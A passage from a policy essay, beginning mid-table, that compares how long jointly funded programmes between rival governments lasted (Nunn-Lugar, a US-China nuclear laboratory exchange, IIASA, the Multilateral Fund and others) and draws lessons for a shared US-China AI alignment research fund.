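| Clean Energy Research Center | Each side paid its own | $150 million for the first five years | About a decade from 2009 | Pollution and climate | Moderate, mainly commercial | Political pressure in Washington |
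| Nuclear laboratory exchange | Each side paid its own | Much less than the Russian programme | 1994–99 | Theft and spread of nuclear weapons | Very high | Spying allegations |
| Multilateral Fund | Richer countries, by fixed scale | $240 million for 1991–93; $965 million for 2024–26 | Since 1991 | Loss of the ozone layer | Low | Still running, despite some unpaid shares |

A stronger shared danger does not seem to make funding last longer. Nunn-Lugar lasted 23 years in Russia, but the exchange with China lasted five, although both aimed to keep nuclear material away from thieves. ITER responds to no comparable danger, yet rivals have stayed in it through a war in Europe. Fear seems to help more with starting programmes than with sustaining them. Congress took three months after the Moscow coup to find $400 million, while the institute near Vienna, which dealt with slower problems, took six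 years to negotiate. Fear probably also affects how much governments pay, since Nunn-Lugar was far larger than either programme with China.

The form of payment doesn't fully explain which programmes lasted either. The Clean Energy Research Center and the nuclear exchange involved the same two countries, and in both each side paid its own scientists. The energy center continued through a change of president and a trade war, but the nuclear exchange ended after a spying scandal. Form matters more for whether the work can continue after a partner leaves. Suppose each of two governments independently has a 10% chance of withdrawing in any year. A programme that needs both has only a 12% chance of lasting ten years. If it can continue with one, the chance that at least one government is still paying after ten years is about 58%. IIASA had many members and kept working without American government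 money, whereas a two-country exchange has no other members to continue it.

Domestic politics played a part wherever money stopped, as it does in every government decision. The president's party was a poor predictor of whether funding continued. One Republican president cut the money for IIASA and another restored it, while the Clean Energy Research Center survived a Republican president and ended under a Democrat. It seems to matter more whether somebody with power has a reason to defend the programme. Senator Lugar was still seeking to extend Nunn-Lugar's reach more than a decade after it began. The Moscow centre lost its patron when Rosatom's interests changed. The nuclear exchange lost its strongest supporter in the Energy Department, Charles Curtis, in 1997, two years before the scandal.

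The sensitivity of the shared knowledge is the explanation that best fits how these arrangements ended. Complaints about spying or access to secret sites helped to end both Russian programmes, the nuclear exchange, and America's first period at IIASA. In the Clean Energy Research Center, companies worried about losing their technology. The two arrangements that have run without a break under their present agreements deal with fusion and refrigerants, which have less immediate military value. Nunn-Lugar is the exception, because it took Americans into some of Russia's most secret facilities for two decades. Russia allowed this while it was too poor to turn the money down, and ended the access once it could afford to.

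Even when there were no actual secrets to protect, officials feared what Soviet scientists might learn at IIASA, which studied forests and population. Seven cases are too few to rank these explanations with confidence, particularly since they overlap. A spying scandal, for example, involves sensitive knowledge, but politicians decide how strongly to respond.

### What carries over to AI

Histories make joint funding seem to last longer than it does, because people write more about programmes that survived. Suppose rivals start 20 joint programmes and 15 fail within three years. If historians write about four of the five survivors but only three of the failures, a reader will find that four programmes in seven lasted, when the true figure is one in four. Many proposals never receive any money. The cases above were also chosen to show different ways of paying, so their average lifetime does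 not predict how long an AI fund would last.

The nuclear and ozone programmes could also measure their results. Officials could count missiles, locked vaults and kilograms of uranium. Scientists could measure banned chemicals in the air, and in 2018 they noticed that one of these, CFC-11, was declining more slowly than expected. Measurements in South Korea and Japan later traced much of the extra pollution to eastern China. Alignment has no comparable measure, since a fund could count papers and safety tests, but these can multiply without making AI any safer. A senator defending alignment funding in its tenth year would therefore have a harder job than Lugar had.

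The scientists in the Russian programmes and the nuclear exchange worked mostly for their governments, which could order them to take part or to stop. But the most advanced AI systems belong to companies, so two governments could sign an agreement and still have little to exchange. In the closest precedent, the Clean Energy Research Center, companies held back the technology they already owned. A joint AI programme would probably do better to develop new tools that both sides agree to publish than to ask companies to open up their existing models.

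Despite these differences, some lessons still apply. A programme needs defenders in both countries whose own interests it serves. An alignment fund could look for them in agencies that use the research, such as a regulator that needs tests for AI systems in hospitals. The partners should also contribute as equals where they can. China can afford its own research, and it would probably resent the role that Russia eventually rejected.

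The 2004 letter failed because nobody in Washington would say in writing that the nuclear exchange had benefited the United States, a claim that had become politically dangerous. As an easier precaution, two governments that fund alignment research together could publish a joint statement every year on what each had learned and what rules their scientists had followed. The exchange's elaborate controls did not prevent a scandal, and these statements would not either. But officials who wanted to resume the work afterwards could cite what their own government had already said.

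IIASA shows the value of having another funder ready to pay when a government leaves. Charities could promise in advance to cover a missing contribution for a year or two, which would keep research teams together while diplomats argued. They could replace a contribution of a few million dollars, but not a large share of a $3.6 billion budget.

A joint fund may not need to be permanent. Schweitzer expected the Moscow centre, which was meant to get scientists through a crisis, to be needed for ten years. If the most dangerous period for AI comes within the next decade, a programme that lasted as long as the Clean Energy Research Center might be enough. But if the programme took six years to negotiate, as IIASA did, more than half of that decade would pass before it began.
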